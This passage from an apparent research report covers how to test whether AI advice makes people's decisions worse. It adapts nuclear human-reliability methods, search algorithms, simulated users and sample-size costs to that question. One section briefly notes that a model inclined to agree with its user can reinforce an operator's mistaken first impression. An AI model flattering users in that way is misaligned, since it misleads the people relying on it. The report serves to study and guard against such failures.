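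Variation in the AI's output poses another difficulty. A nuclear instrument with a known fault gives a predictable reading, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, makes a similar distinction between language models and other machine-learning systems, which engineers can to some extent test for giving the same output from the same input. The evaluator can deal with this by separating two quantities:

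P(wrong decision) = Σ<sub>*o*</sub> P(output *o* | case) × P(wrong decision | output *o*, case, person, conditions)

The evaluator can first run the software many times on each case, without participants, to estimate how often each kind of output occurs. The evaluator then shows participants saved examples of each kind to estimate the chance that it leads to a wrong decision. This works less well for a long conversation with a chatbot, because the user's questions help determine the output. In that case, the evaluator has to let participants use the live system and record what happens.

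Developers may also update a model before anyone has finished testing it. The evaluator can reuse the description of a dangerous context, the filings and the unaided scores after an update. They can run the new model on the old filings and recruit people again only if the dangerous output has become more common or looks different. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes something similar, with tests on real participants mainly for systems close to deployment and cheaper substitutes for earlier versions. An update could make wrong answers more persuasive without the evaluator noticing, so some repeat tests with people are necessary even if the outputs look the same.

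Finally, nuclear crews follow detailed procedures, from which analysts can infer what a crew will probably do next. Most people who use AI have no comparable procedures. Court reviewers at least have a list of legal requirements, but someone asking a chatbot about a headache can start anywhere and stop at any time. The evaluator can watch a sample of users, describe the few most common ways they work, and treat differences between users as ATHEANA analysts treat differences between crews. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, for instance, users who began with only part of the relevant information would be one group. The search will be less complete than in a control room, and it is more manageable for one decision than for everything people might ask a chatbot.

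### Joint Activity Testing

The closest existing method is Joint Activity Testing, which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods developed at Ohio State University from 2020. Woods also did some of the research behind the NRC's list of features that make situations confusing. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, the three researchers' 2025 article in AI Frontiers, describes how they test people and AI together on increasingly difficult cases, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. They report the results separately instead of averaging them.

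Their largest test involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed vital signs and laboratory results from ten real intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient. They worked under four conditions: with no AI help, with the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both.

The researchers measured how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. With the most accurate AI predictions, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. With the most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse. A 100% fall means participants no longer distinguished emergencies from other cases, and a larger fall means they were more worried about the other cases than about the emergencies.

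This is clear evidence that the AI made the nurses' decisions worse, since the study also tested nurses without it. Comparing the nurses and the AI separately would have been misleading, because the AI did badly on some cases that unaided nurses found easy, which made the two seem to complement each other. When nurses saw the AI's wrong predictions on those cases, they got the cases wrong too.

The annotations gave little protection. On their own, they had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker, and adding them to the prediction made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants followed the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the annotated data did not support it.

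If every prediction were as helpful or as misleading as these extremes, the break-even error rate would be between 31% and 41%, depending on which figures one pairs. Real predictions fall between the extremes, so this range is only a rough guide. The study also had only ten cases and mostly student participants, and it measured ratings of concern rather than decisions to call a doctor.

Stein describes a randomised trial with American clinicians that had similar results. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while deliberately biased AI lowered it to 11.3 points below their unaided score. When the biased AI came with explanations, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not significantly different statistically from the loss without them.

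Joint Activity Testing already covers the testing step of the adapted procedure. It also requires variation in how well the AI performs, which most uplift studies leave to chance. A guide-word search could help testers using this method choose cases and describe them by features that people can recognise in advance. For example, a hospital can look for "the patient's heart rate has risen slowly over several hours", whereas evaluators can establish only afterwards that "the AI's prediction is misleading".

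Morey and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower, more expensive and more demanding than automated tests, although most of their earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. They also warn against relying on repairs alone, because tests will always miss some failures and a repair can create new ones. They want evaluations to help people recognise and recover from AI mistakes in general. In the court example, this would be a reason to show reviewers which pages the software had searched, rather than only correct its retrieval of payment dates.

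### AI advice as a cause of human error

*Nuclear AI Wiki* (Hildebrandt, 2026), a collection of pages based on six reports about AI in nuclear control rooms, treats AI advice as a new source of error-forcing contexts. A fluent recommendation can make a wrong action look right, and a model that tends to agree with its user can strengthen an operator's mistaken first impression. Its *ATHEANA* page lists three questions for the search: what plant conditions could lead the AI to give wrong advice, how that advice would fit with what operators expect, and what would make them follow it instead of noticing the error.

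These questions would apply to the court with little change. They also improve on searching only for AI errors, because analysts who use them look for errors that match the user's expectations. A reviewer who has just passed 50 valid claims expects the next one to be valid, so a wrong "satisfied" is more dangerous than a wrong "not satisfied".

To estimate probabilities, Nuclear AI Wiki's *PSA Integration* divides each decision into four outcomes, according to whether the AI is right and whether the operator follows it. Write *e* for the AI's error rate, *f* for the share of wrong recommendations that operators follow, and *v* for the share of right ones that they override. If overriding wrong advice always leads to the right action, and overriding right advice always leads to a wrong one, then

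P(wrong action) = *ef* + (1 − *e*)*v*

With invented values of 5% for *e*, 60% for *f* and 2% for *v*, operators take the wrong action 4.9% of the time. The AI has made their decisions worse if they would take the wrong action 3% of the time without it, but has improved them if they would do so 8% of the time. An analyst looking for degradation would therefore have to add a branch for operators working without the AI. The four outcomes also leave out cases in which the AI gives no warning, and cases in which operators reject wrong advice but choose a different wrong action.

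Hildebrandt and Bye, both at the Norwegian research institute IFE, disagree about how much existing methods need to change. According to Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 5*, ATHEANA, IDHEAS-ECA and a simpler method called SPAR-H all need extending. SPAR-H, for example, cannot represent how an operator's response depends on both the AI's recommendation and the operator's previous action. Bye suggests that AI may not introduce new kinds of failure compared with other automation, because the person's role is what matters. He expects most modern methods to work because they start from the person.

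The disagreement matters more for estimating probabilities than for finding contexts. Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* recommends using ATHEANA to find dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to analyse how the error would occur, and SPAR-H to estimate its probability. The numbers in its examples are illustrative because, as of April 2026, there were no data on operators using AI advice in nuclear plants. Neither writer reports a trial in which analysts searched for misleading AI advice and then tested their predictions on crews.

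Stein writes about slower work, in which engineers and regulators spend months reviewing safety documents. More time should help people think independently, but it also lets them get used to a reliable AI, lose practice at checking by hand, and assume that a colleague has checked. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. A four-hour session with law students is too short to show such gradual changes, but the planned year-long court study could show them if researchers occasionally gave staff a test filing with a known defect and a wrong recommendation.

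Another reason to test whole teams is that one model can give many colleagues the same misleading advice, as *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) points out. The paper suggests exposing a team to a shared AI failure and measuring whether the team's checks and escalation procedures still protect the final result. At the court, a second reviewer who sees the same incomplete citation may provide much less protection than the organisation expects.

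### When assistance should not make decisions worse

A simple model shows what a reviewer has to contribute for an assisted review to be at least as good as an unaided one. Suppose that an unaided person finds a share *h* of all defects and the AI finds a share *a*. The person keeps everything the AI finds, then looks for what it missed. If seeing the AI's output leaves the person with only a fraction *r* of their usual ability to find the rest, and the two miss defects independently, then together they find

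*a* + (1 − *a*)*rh*

This is at least as good as *h* if

*r* ≥ (*h* − *a*) / [(1 − *a*)*h*]

The formula rearranges one from *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical work on engineers who use AI to look for hazards. If an engineer alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%, as Siddique assumes, the engineer has to keep about 67% of their ability to find what the AI missed.

Siddique expects engineers to keep far less of their ability. The AI's list narrows what they think of (a factor of 0.8), checking that list takes most of their attention (0.3), they drop some findings that the AI did not make (0.7), and managers cut the time available (0.6). Multiplied together, these factors leave about 10% of the engineer's ability, and the engineer and the AI together find only 68% of the hazards. To do no harm, the AI would have to find about 84% by itself. Siddique gives 74%,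 but that does not follow from the formula.

The four factors are guesses, as Siddique acknowledges, and existing data suggest a smaller effect. In the mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers with the software kept about 46% of their ability to detect cancers it had not marked. In the data from Shi and colleagues, committees shown candidate answers kept 56% of theirs. If engineers kept half their ability, the AI would need to find about 74% of hazards. In the invented court results, reviewers catch 45% instead of 70%, so they keep 64% of their ability. An evaluator can measure the fraction kept by comparing aided and unaided people on defects the AI misses.

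Siddique also compares other ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Hazards found, according to Siddique |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% |
| AI first, then the engineer reviews | 68% |
| AI only formats and cross-references documents | 84% |
| Engineers and AI work separately, then combine results | 88% |
| Engineer first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The comparison is biased toward the last two arrangements. The 88% for separate work is based on three engineers, but the AI-first figure is based on one. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84%, slightly less than the engineer scores alone. The 90% for the engineer-first arrangement is based on the engineer having as much time as before. If managers cut that time as much as in the AI-first case, the result would fall to about 67%, and going first would no longer be an advantage. The model also assumes that engineers keep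 everything they found themselves, although physicians in the dermatology experiment gave up some right answers after seeing the AI's. It counts the hazards people find but not false alarms.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of an AI that checks for hazards alongside a person. If the person catches 80% of hazards and the AI 60%, both miss only 8% (0.2 × 0.4), provided their mistakes are unrelated and the person works as carefully as before. If their mistakes are unrelated, the person's detection rate could fall to 50% before the pair did worse than the person had done alone. If the AI misses everything the person misses, it adds nothing, and any loss of care makes the result worse.

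Another approach is to limit how often the AI makes a person's answer worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that give people a shortlist of possible answers. Such a system does harm when someone who would have decided correctly without it decides wrongly with it. Designers can keep the average rate of this harm below a limit the user chooses, but this lowers accuracy somewhat. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies a similar rule when the person proposes a shortlist first. The AI may revise the list but should rarely remove a right answer from it.

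*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the idea to conversations. Its algorithm kept the rate of harm near the chosen limit in simulated medical diagnosis and in an experiment where people solved picture puzzles. A limit on the overall rate still allows a much higher rate in a rare context. Algorithms that adjust as they go also need feedback on which earlier answers were right, and a court that hears from 6% of defendants will seldom have it.

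For the court, the most practical of these arrangements is probably to have reviewers enter the date of last payment themselves before they see the recommendation, so that they search the filing at least once without the AI's citation in front of them. But the assistant saved the most time, about a third, on finding that date, and much of that saving would be lost. The court could limit the loss by requiring this step only for long filings, if the experiment confirms that those are where the software misses pages.

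## Can simulated users do the searching?

A program that simulates the user can work through thousands of contexts in less time than it takes to recruit one volunteer. Researchers have used such programs to look for accidents that would confuse nuclear operators and for situations in which a robot fails its user. These searches find failures, but in recent tests, language models simulating users have not matched people's behaviour closely enough to replace human participants.

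### Simulated operators

In the 1980s, the NRC funded an AI program to simulate the supervisor in a nuclear control room. Engineers already used computer models to predict how a reactor would behave in an accident, and *Cognitive Environment Simulation* (Woods, Roth and Pople, 1987) describes a plan to predict how the people running it would behave. Analysts would run many variants of an accident and look for the minimum conditions that led the simulated operator to choose a wrong action.

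The program, CES, took in 188 readings from a plant simulator every ten seconds. It compared them with what its rules predicted, searched for faults that could explain any difference, and recommended actions, which a person then entered into the simulator. Analysts could change the accident, for example by disabling a gauge, or change the rules to represent a less experienced operator.

Woods, Pople and Roth (1990), in *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance*, report three test runs, all involving a burst tube in a steam generator:

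- In the simplest accident, a radiation alarm went off and CES recognised the burst tube within about two minutes.
- In a harder version, a power cut disabled the alarm and damaged the seals on the reactor's main pumps, which also began to leak. One of the program's rules stated that a seal leak can lower the water level only moderately. The level was falling faster than that, so CES looked for another fault. It found the burst tube about seven minutes after the reactor shut down.
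- The last run repeated the harder accident without the limit in that rule. CES attributed the whole fall to the seals, missed the burst tube, and recommended reopening valves that could release radioactive steam.

The last run traced an error of commission to one missing piece of knowledge, which a plant could then cover in training.

The evidence that real operators would behave this way was thin. Woods and colleagues put three pairs of control room instructors through a similar accident. All three pairs found the burst tube, but they took 13 to 18 minutes, about twice as long as CES took. None made the mistake from the last run, but that run represented a novice and the instructors were experts. The researchers had also extended the program's reasoning to handle these accidents and had used earlier data on real crews to write its rules. Its agreement with people is therefore weaker evidence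 than a prediction made in advance would have been.

A panel of outside experts praised CES as a major advance but called it "green" and untested. Participants in a later workshop examined how risk analysts could use CES results, but they had to work with hypothetical results because the runs were not finished.

To turn the results into probabilities, Woods and colleagues assumed that anyone with the same knowledge in the same situation would almost certainly act as CES did. Of nine crews they studied that faced a burst tube without the alarm, one went looking for a burst. Four noticed that the water level in one steam generator was much higher than in the others, and four found the fault only when the level kept rising even though almost no water was going in. CES would need different settings to reproduce each pattern, and analysts would still have to find out how common each one is.

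HUNTER, a newer program from Idaho National Laboratory, simulates an operator following written procedures while a model of the plant responds. According to *Human Error Dynamic Simulation of Work as Performed*, the original version contained only the correct path through each procedure. The simulated operator could fail a step at random or run out of time, but could not follow a wrong path. In theory there are infinitely many wrong paths, so the developers added only the kinds of deviation they had seen in a study of people using computer-based procedures. This makes the simulation more realistic, but HUNTER cannot reveal a kind of mistake that nobody has yet observed. The developers still had to check whether these deviations occur in accidents other than the two HUNTER covers.

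### How an automated search works

CES analysts chose each variant of an accident by hand. A modern search program chooses the next one itself, using the results so far. Applied to the court assistant described earlier, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator describes each context with a few variables, such as the length of the filing, the position of the page that contradicts the claim, and how many pages the reviewer opens beyond those the assistant cites.
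2. The program creates a case with those features and runs the assistant on it. It then simulates the reviewer's decision many times with the assistant's output and many times without it.
3. It scores the context by the difference:

   degradation = P(right decision without AI) − P(right decision with AI)

4. It makes small changes to the contexts with high scores, tests the new versions, and repeats.

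Without the unaided runs, the program would collect cases that are hard for everyone.

A program that searches only for the highest score tends to return many versions of one failure, and that failure may be absurd. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, give the example of someone who keeps pushing a robot's joystick in the wrong direction, which is certain to make the robot fail but teaches the designer nothing.

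*Quality-diversity search* looks for the worst case of each kind instead. The evaluator picks two or more features to vary and divides their possible values into a grid. In the court example, one axis could be the length of the filing and the other the number of extra pages the reviewer opens. The program starts with random contexts and places each in the matching cell. It then picks a filled cell at random, slightly alters its context, and tests the result. The program keeps the new context if it belongs in an empty cell or scores higher than the one already there. The finished grid shows where the team fails and how badly.

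The map is easy to misread because each cell shows the worst context found, not a typical one. A cell with a very high score may contain one harmful context among thousands of harmless ones.

Random variation also exaggerates the scores. Suppose assistance makes no difference anywhere, the simulated reviewer is right 80% of the time, and the program runs each context 50 times with the AI and 50 times without. The measured difference will typically be off by about 8 points. If the program tries 100 contexts in a cell and keeps the worst, it will report a false loss of about 20 points, on average. The evaluator should therefore rerun every context on the finished map and use only the new results.

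### Searches on human–robot teams

A robot can do well in a study and still fail in someone's home. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, imagines a robot arm that helps people cook and performs well with every participant in a study. The robot is then used in a home where the stove is far from the sink, an arrangement the study didn't include.

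Fontaine and Nikolaidis searched for such arrangements in a simpler task. A person steers a robot arm towards a bottle with a joystick, while the robot guesses which bottle the person wants and helps move the arm towards it. Their program varied the positions of the bottles and the path of a simulated user, and scored each scenario by how long the arm took to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of ten seconds. They compared MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method, with random search and with CMA-ES, a method that concentrates on the highest scores. Each method tested 10,000 scenarios in about 20 minutes on a powerful computer.

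| Features on the map | Cells filled by random search | By CMA-ES | By MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two bottles; how rational the user's movements are | 22% | 25% | 63% |
| Distance between two bottles; how far the user strays from the best path | 48% | 39% | 63% |
| The same features with three bottles | 42% | 35% | 57% |

Some failures were predictable, such as the robot choosing the wrong bottle when the user steered erratically. But the robot also failed with a nearly perfect user if one bottle stood directly behind the other. It stopped at the nearer bottle and stayed there. The researchers traced this to a formula that made the robot too confident about any object close to it, and the failure disappeared when they removed one term from the formula.

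The simulated user also contributed to the failure. It pushed the joystick more gently as the arm approached each point on its path, so the robot could overpower it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that a user who pushed as hard as possible would free the arm. A real person would probably push that hard, and would have an annoying struggle with the robot instead of a complete failure.

The search also didn't measure whether the robot's help made performance worse, because the program never simulated the user steering without it. A slow result could mean that the help did harm or that the task was hard.

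Longer tasks take more computation to simulate. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, dealt with this by training a neural network to predict the result of a scenario without running it. Their program searches the network's predictions for promising scenarios, runs only those in the full simulation, and retrains the network on the results. With the same number of full simulations, this method produced better maps than the older methods in two of three settings. In the third, it did no better than MAP-Elites. In the joystick task, it also found failures that MAP-Elites missed, where the user was nearly perfect and the objects were far apart.

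Some of the failures the program found occurred only because of bugs in the simulation, such as places that the real arm could reach but the simulated one could not. To check that others could happen in reality, Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios with a real robot and a person who copied the simulated user's movements. This showed that the robot fails if someone moves that way, but not that anyone would. They did not run a trial in which people moved freely, because the failures are so rare that it would need very many participants.

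### Learning from people's decisions

An evaluator could instead train the prediction model on real people's decisions, as Povyakalo and colleagues did when they fitted a pair of models to mammogram readings. To look specifically for over-reliance, the evaluator could model the probability that someone accepts wrong advice and see where it is highest.

A search program could then explore the fitted models using very few resources. But it would tend to select regions where the models overestimate the harm, which is most likely where there are few data. Bhatt and colleagues could correct such errors by running another simulation. Correcting a model of human decisions requires new participants, however, so the evaluator would have to alternate between searching and running small experiments.

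Data from people also capture behaviour that a programmer might not think to include. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) had 23 real pilots attempt two difficult take-offs from a mountain airport in a flight simulator. Some could consult Claude 3 Opus, a language model that could search aircraft manuals and other flying guides. The others had LISA, a system that gives short, unprompted warnings based on past accidents.

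On the first take-off, the engine had lost some power and the right decision was to stop. Every pilot with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. On the second take-off, all the pilots with LISA climbed to safety, but only four of the 11 with the language model did.

Nine of those 11 had stopped using the language model by the second flight. The two who still consulted it got wrong advice about the wing flaps, and both crashed. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly lowered, so the advice confirmed what many pilots already believed, but it was wrong for this aircraft. A simulated pilot who asked for help on every flight would have received this advice far more often than the real pilots did.

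It is unclear whether the language model made the pilots' decisions worse. No group flew without an assistant, and five of the nine pilots who ignored the language model on the second flight also crashed.

### Do simulated users make real users' mistakes?

Evaluators increasingly use language models as simulated users, because the models can read the same text as a person and answer in words. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) is the most direct test of whether these simulated users rely on AI as people do. Wang and Hu used an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the AI's wording expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty. Wang and Hu gave the same choice to several language models.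 The table shows how often people and four of the models relied on the AI, averaged over the five subjects.

| | Strong certainty | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 10% | 13% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| Phi 3.5 | 93% | 93% | 77% |

A search using Phi would flag almost any context in which the AI was wrong, and one using the smallest Qwen model would flag none.

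Larger models did better with a different method, which used the probability the model gave to each choice. The most accurate, Mistral Small, was still off by 22.5 percentage points on average. A search depends more on differences between contexts, so Wang and Hu also compared how much reliance changed from one subject to another. Mistral Small's error on these differences was 8.3 points, compared with about 3.5 for repeating the experiment with new people and 4.6 for assuming that the subject makes no difference.

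Another model, with 72 billion parameters, ranked the 15 combinations of subject and certainty by reliance in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.87). But most of that order reflects the obvious fact that people rely more on confident answers. Using only people's average reliance at each level of certainty gives a correlation of 0.94.

These results are a warning about simulated users, but they don't settle the question. All the models were small or medium-sized and from 2024, far behind today's best models. The human results come from one experiment, and its published data don't include individual choices. Rel-A.I. measured reliance on answers, right or wrong, so it did not measure over-reliance itself.

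Newer models have other problems when they simulate users in conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people carried out 165 customer service tasks with an AI agent, and 31 language models then did the same tasks as simulated customers. The simulated customers were more cooperative than people, gave more of the relevant information at the start, and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to try something else without complaining. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

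This could hide the problem Bean and colleagues found in their medical trial, where people often left out important symptoms and did worse than simulated users.

An evaluator cannot correct for this by assuming that simulated users always do too well. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They also failed in different ways from people and were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Switching the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

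### What a simulated failure is worth

When a simulated user fails in some context, that is a reason to test the context on people. For example, Mistral Small relied on a confident AI 13.3 percentage points more often when the AI's stated specialty matched the question. Rel-A.I. did not test this effect separately, so these data don't show whether people do the same, but an experiment could easily find out.

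Simulated users can be useful for choosing which contexts to test, even if they are often wrong. Suppose that assistance makes decisions worse in 50 of 1,000 contexts, and that the simulation flags 60% of those 50 and 10% of the rest. It then flags 125 contexts, 30 of them harmful. An evaluator who tests the flagged contexts on people will find harm in 24% of them, compared with 5% of contexts chosen at random. But the simulation also misses 20 harmful contexts, or 40% of the harmful ones, so the evaluator can leave unflagged contexts until later but can't assume they are safe. If the simulation flagged 10% of harmful and harmless contexts alike, testing the flagged ones would find harm no more often than testing contexts at random.

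The evaluator can estimate these rates by running the simulation on contexts in which researchers have already tested people with and without AI, such as the intensive care cases in the nursing study. The set should include contexts where assistance helped and others where it did harm. Unpublished results are better, because published ones may be in the language model's training data.

### Language models as assistants to analysts

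A language model could also help with the search without simulating the user, by applying guide words to a description of the work, summarising incident reports, or drafting the reasons for keeping a context. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, warns that a model doing this kind of work may invent facts about a plant, assume a procedure contains a step it has not seen, or apply what is true of one type of reactor to another. It may also give a probability without showing the assumptions behind it. Fluent writing makes these mistakes harder to notice. Giving the model the right documents helps, but it can still use them at the wrong stage of the analysis or to support a conclusion they do not justify.

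Hildebrandt proposes splitting the analysis into small steps, each with a list of permitted sources and a fixed format for the result. In an invented example about a burst steam generator tube, the model has to label each statement according to the evidence for it, and it cannot move on if an essential document is missing. Analysts would test the system by removing a document from some cases and checking whether it reports the gap. The proposal is plausible, but Hildebrandt does not measure how many errors it prevents.

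The risk also depends on whether the model is adding contexts to the list or removing them. An analyst can reject an unrealistic addition in a few minutes, but if the model wrongly dismisses a dangerous context, nobody may look at it again. Evaluators can therefore let a model add contexts fairly freely, but a person should check every context it proposes to remove.

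## How much can a search cover, and what does it cost?

Guide words, simulations and language models can produce contexts much faster than an evaluator can test them on people. For example, an evaluator might describe a dermatologist's work with an AI assistant using ten features with two settings each, such as a common or rare disease, a clear or blurred photograph, an AI answer with or without citations, and a specialist or trainee doctor. These features give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, contexts.

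To test one context, the evaluator compares people who have assistance with people who do not. Write *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> for the two groups' true accuracy and *n* for the number of independent judgements in each group. The measured difference varies by chance, with a standard error of

√([*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / *n*)

At the usual 5% level, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that mark in 80% of studies, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *n* gives

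*n* = 2.80² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% requires 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 judgements in each group. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% requires 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.25) / 0.09, or about 36 in each group.

| Accuracy falls from 80% to | Judgements per group | To test one context | To test all 1,024 |
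|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,090 | 2,180 | 2.2 million |
| 70% | 290 | 580 | 594,000 |
| 60% | 79 | 158 | 162,000 |
| 50% | 36 | 72 | 74,000 |

Shi and colleagues collected nine ratings on each of nearly 4,000 questions, only about a seventeenth of the judgements that a full test for 10-point losses would take. They paid raters $15 for a session of about an hour through Prolific, a recruitment website. Prolific's fee adds a third, according to the budget in *ScrapeBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that also recruited people there. Health professionals cost more. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), they received $25 for 20 to 30 minutes' work if the researchers recruited them directly and $42, or about $100 an hour, if they came through a panel firm. If people judge 12 cases an hour, testing every context for a 10-point loss would cost almost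 $1 million with online workers and about $5 million with clinicians, excluding the researchers' pay.

Confirming a single 30-point loss, by contrast, takes about $600 of clinicians' time, while confirming a 10-point loss costs eight times as much. Strong error-forcing contexts are therefore cheap to confirm once someone has found them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues used only 27 radiologists in a mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions left inexperienced readers about 60 points less accurate than right ones did.

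Waiting for such cases to occur by chance is expensive. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, only 48 of the 736 decisions (6.5%) involved a physician who had been right and then received a wrong answer from the AI. At that rate, an evaluator would have to pay for about 4,400 decisions to observe 290 such cases.

### Covering combinations of features

Software testers also face more combinations than they can try. They often use a *covering array*, a short list of tests in which every combination of a few settings appears. Six tests are enough to include every pair of settings among ten features with two settings each. In this example, each column is a feature, and 1 and 0 are its two settings.

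| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard construction used for this array. Every feature has setting 1 in the first run and in exactly two of the other five, and no two features share the same two. There are ten ways to choose two runs out of five, which is just enough for ten features. Any two features are both 1 in the first run. Because their other two runs differ, each is also 1 in some run where the other is 0. At least one of the two features is 1 in at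 most four of the last five runs, so both are 0 in at least one. Six runs is the proven minimum for ten features, and the number grows slowly, with seven runs enough for 15 features and eight for 35.

Six runs cannot cover every triple, because any three features have eight combinations of settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an array that covers all triples of ten features in 13 runs. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate the share of combinations that a set of tests covers. By that measure, the six runs above cover all 180 pairs of settings, 69% of the 960 triples and 0.6% of the 1,024 full contexts.

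Whether testing every pair of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. In a NASA database that Kuhn and colleagues discuss, 67% of the failures each depended on only one setting, and tests of all pairs would have caught 93%. But they warn that pairwise tests can miss 10% to 40% of faults or more, and *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites research in which testing pairs would reveal 70% of faults and testing triples 90%. Nobody has comparable figures for people misled by an AI. The nuclear example combines two conditions, the icy roof and the methodical crew. At Three Mile Island, the crew had a false indicator light, a rising water level and training that made them fear a full tank, so a test of pairs might not have revealed the danger.

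These arrays are also less efficient for testing people than for testing software. A faulty program usually fails every time it is given the combination of settings that triggers the fault, but a doctor in a misleading situation will sometimes still decide correctly, so each run has to be a whole experiment. To detect 30-point losses, the six runs require 432 judgements and the 13 runs require 936. If one run shows harm, the evaluator still has to work out which of its 45 pairs of settings, if any, is responsible. Another feature in the same run may also hide the harm. For example, a blurred photograph may make doctors distrust a wrong answer they would otherwise accept.

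An array also doesn't reflect how common each combination is. If 1 stands for the riskier setting of every feature, the first run combines ten unusual conditions that may never occur together. Serra and colleagues show that swapping a feature's two settings throughout the array doesn't change the coverage, so the evaluator can make the first run the most ordinary context instead. Some combinations are impossible, such as an AI that gives no answer but cites a source for it. Ruling them out makes the shortest array much harder to find, though software can usually produce a reasonably short one.

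A covering array is most useful when the evaluator has no idea which features interact. A guide-word search starts from reasons to expect trouble and can go directly to a combination of three or four features. An evaluator could use the guide-word search to choose contexts and a small array to check pairs of features that nobody suspected.

### Screening before confirming

Suppose a search leaves 50 plausible contexts, and assistance lowers accuracy from 80% to 50% in five of them and makes no difference in the rest. The evaluator could test all 50 at once, dividing the 5% significance threshold by 50 to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. This takes 78 judgements with assistance and 78 without in each context, or 7,800 in total.

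The evaluator can use fewer judgements by testing in two stages. The first stage collects only 20 judgements per group in each context, or 2,000 in total, and keeps the contexts in which the assisted group gets at least three fewer answers right than the unassisted group. About 89% of the harmful contexts and 16% of the harmless ones will pass, which leaves about 12. The evaluator then tests those 12 on new participants, with 79 judgements per group. Both plans find each harmful context about 80% of the time, but the two-stage plan takes about 3,900 judgements, half as many as the first plan.

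The saving depends on using the first round only to choose which contexts to test again. If the evaluator pooled the results of both rounds, first-round scores that made harmless contexts look harmful by chance would count as evidence of harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends registering the scoring criteria and the rules for excluding participants before collecting data. Here the evaluator should register them between the two rounds, when the temptation to adjust them is greatest.

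*Adaptive allocation* means deciding after each batch of results where to send the next participants. One simple rule, successive halving, drops the half of the contexts where AI assistance looks least likely to make decisions worse, then doubles the number of judgements collected in each remaining context in the next round. With 48 contexts and 10 judgements per group in the first round, four rounds take 3,840 judgements. The last six contexts receive a total of 150 judgements per group, whereas an equal split would give every context 40 per group.

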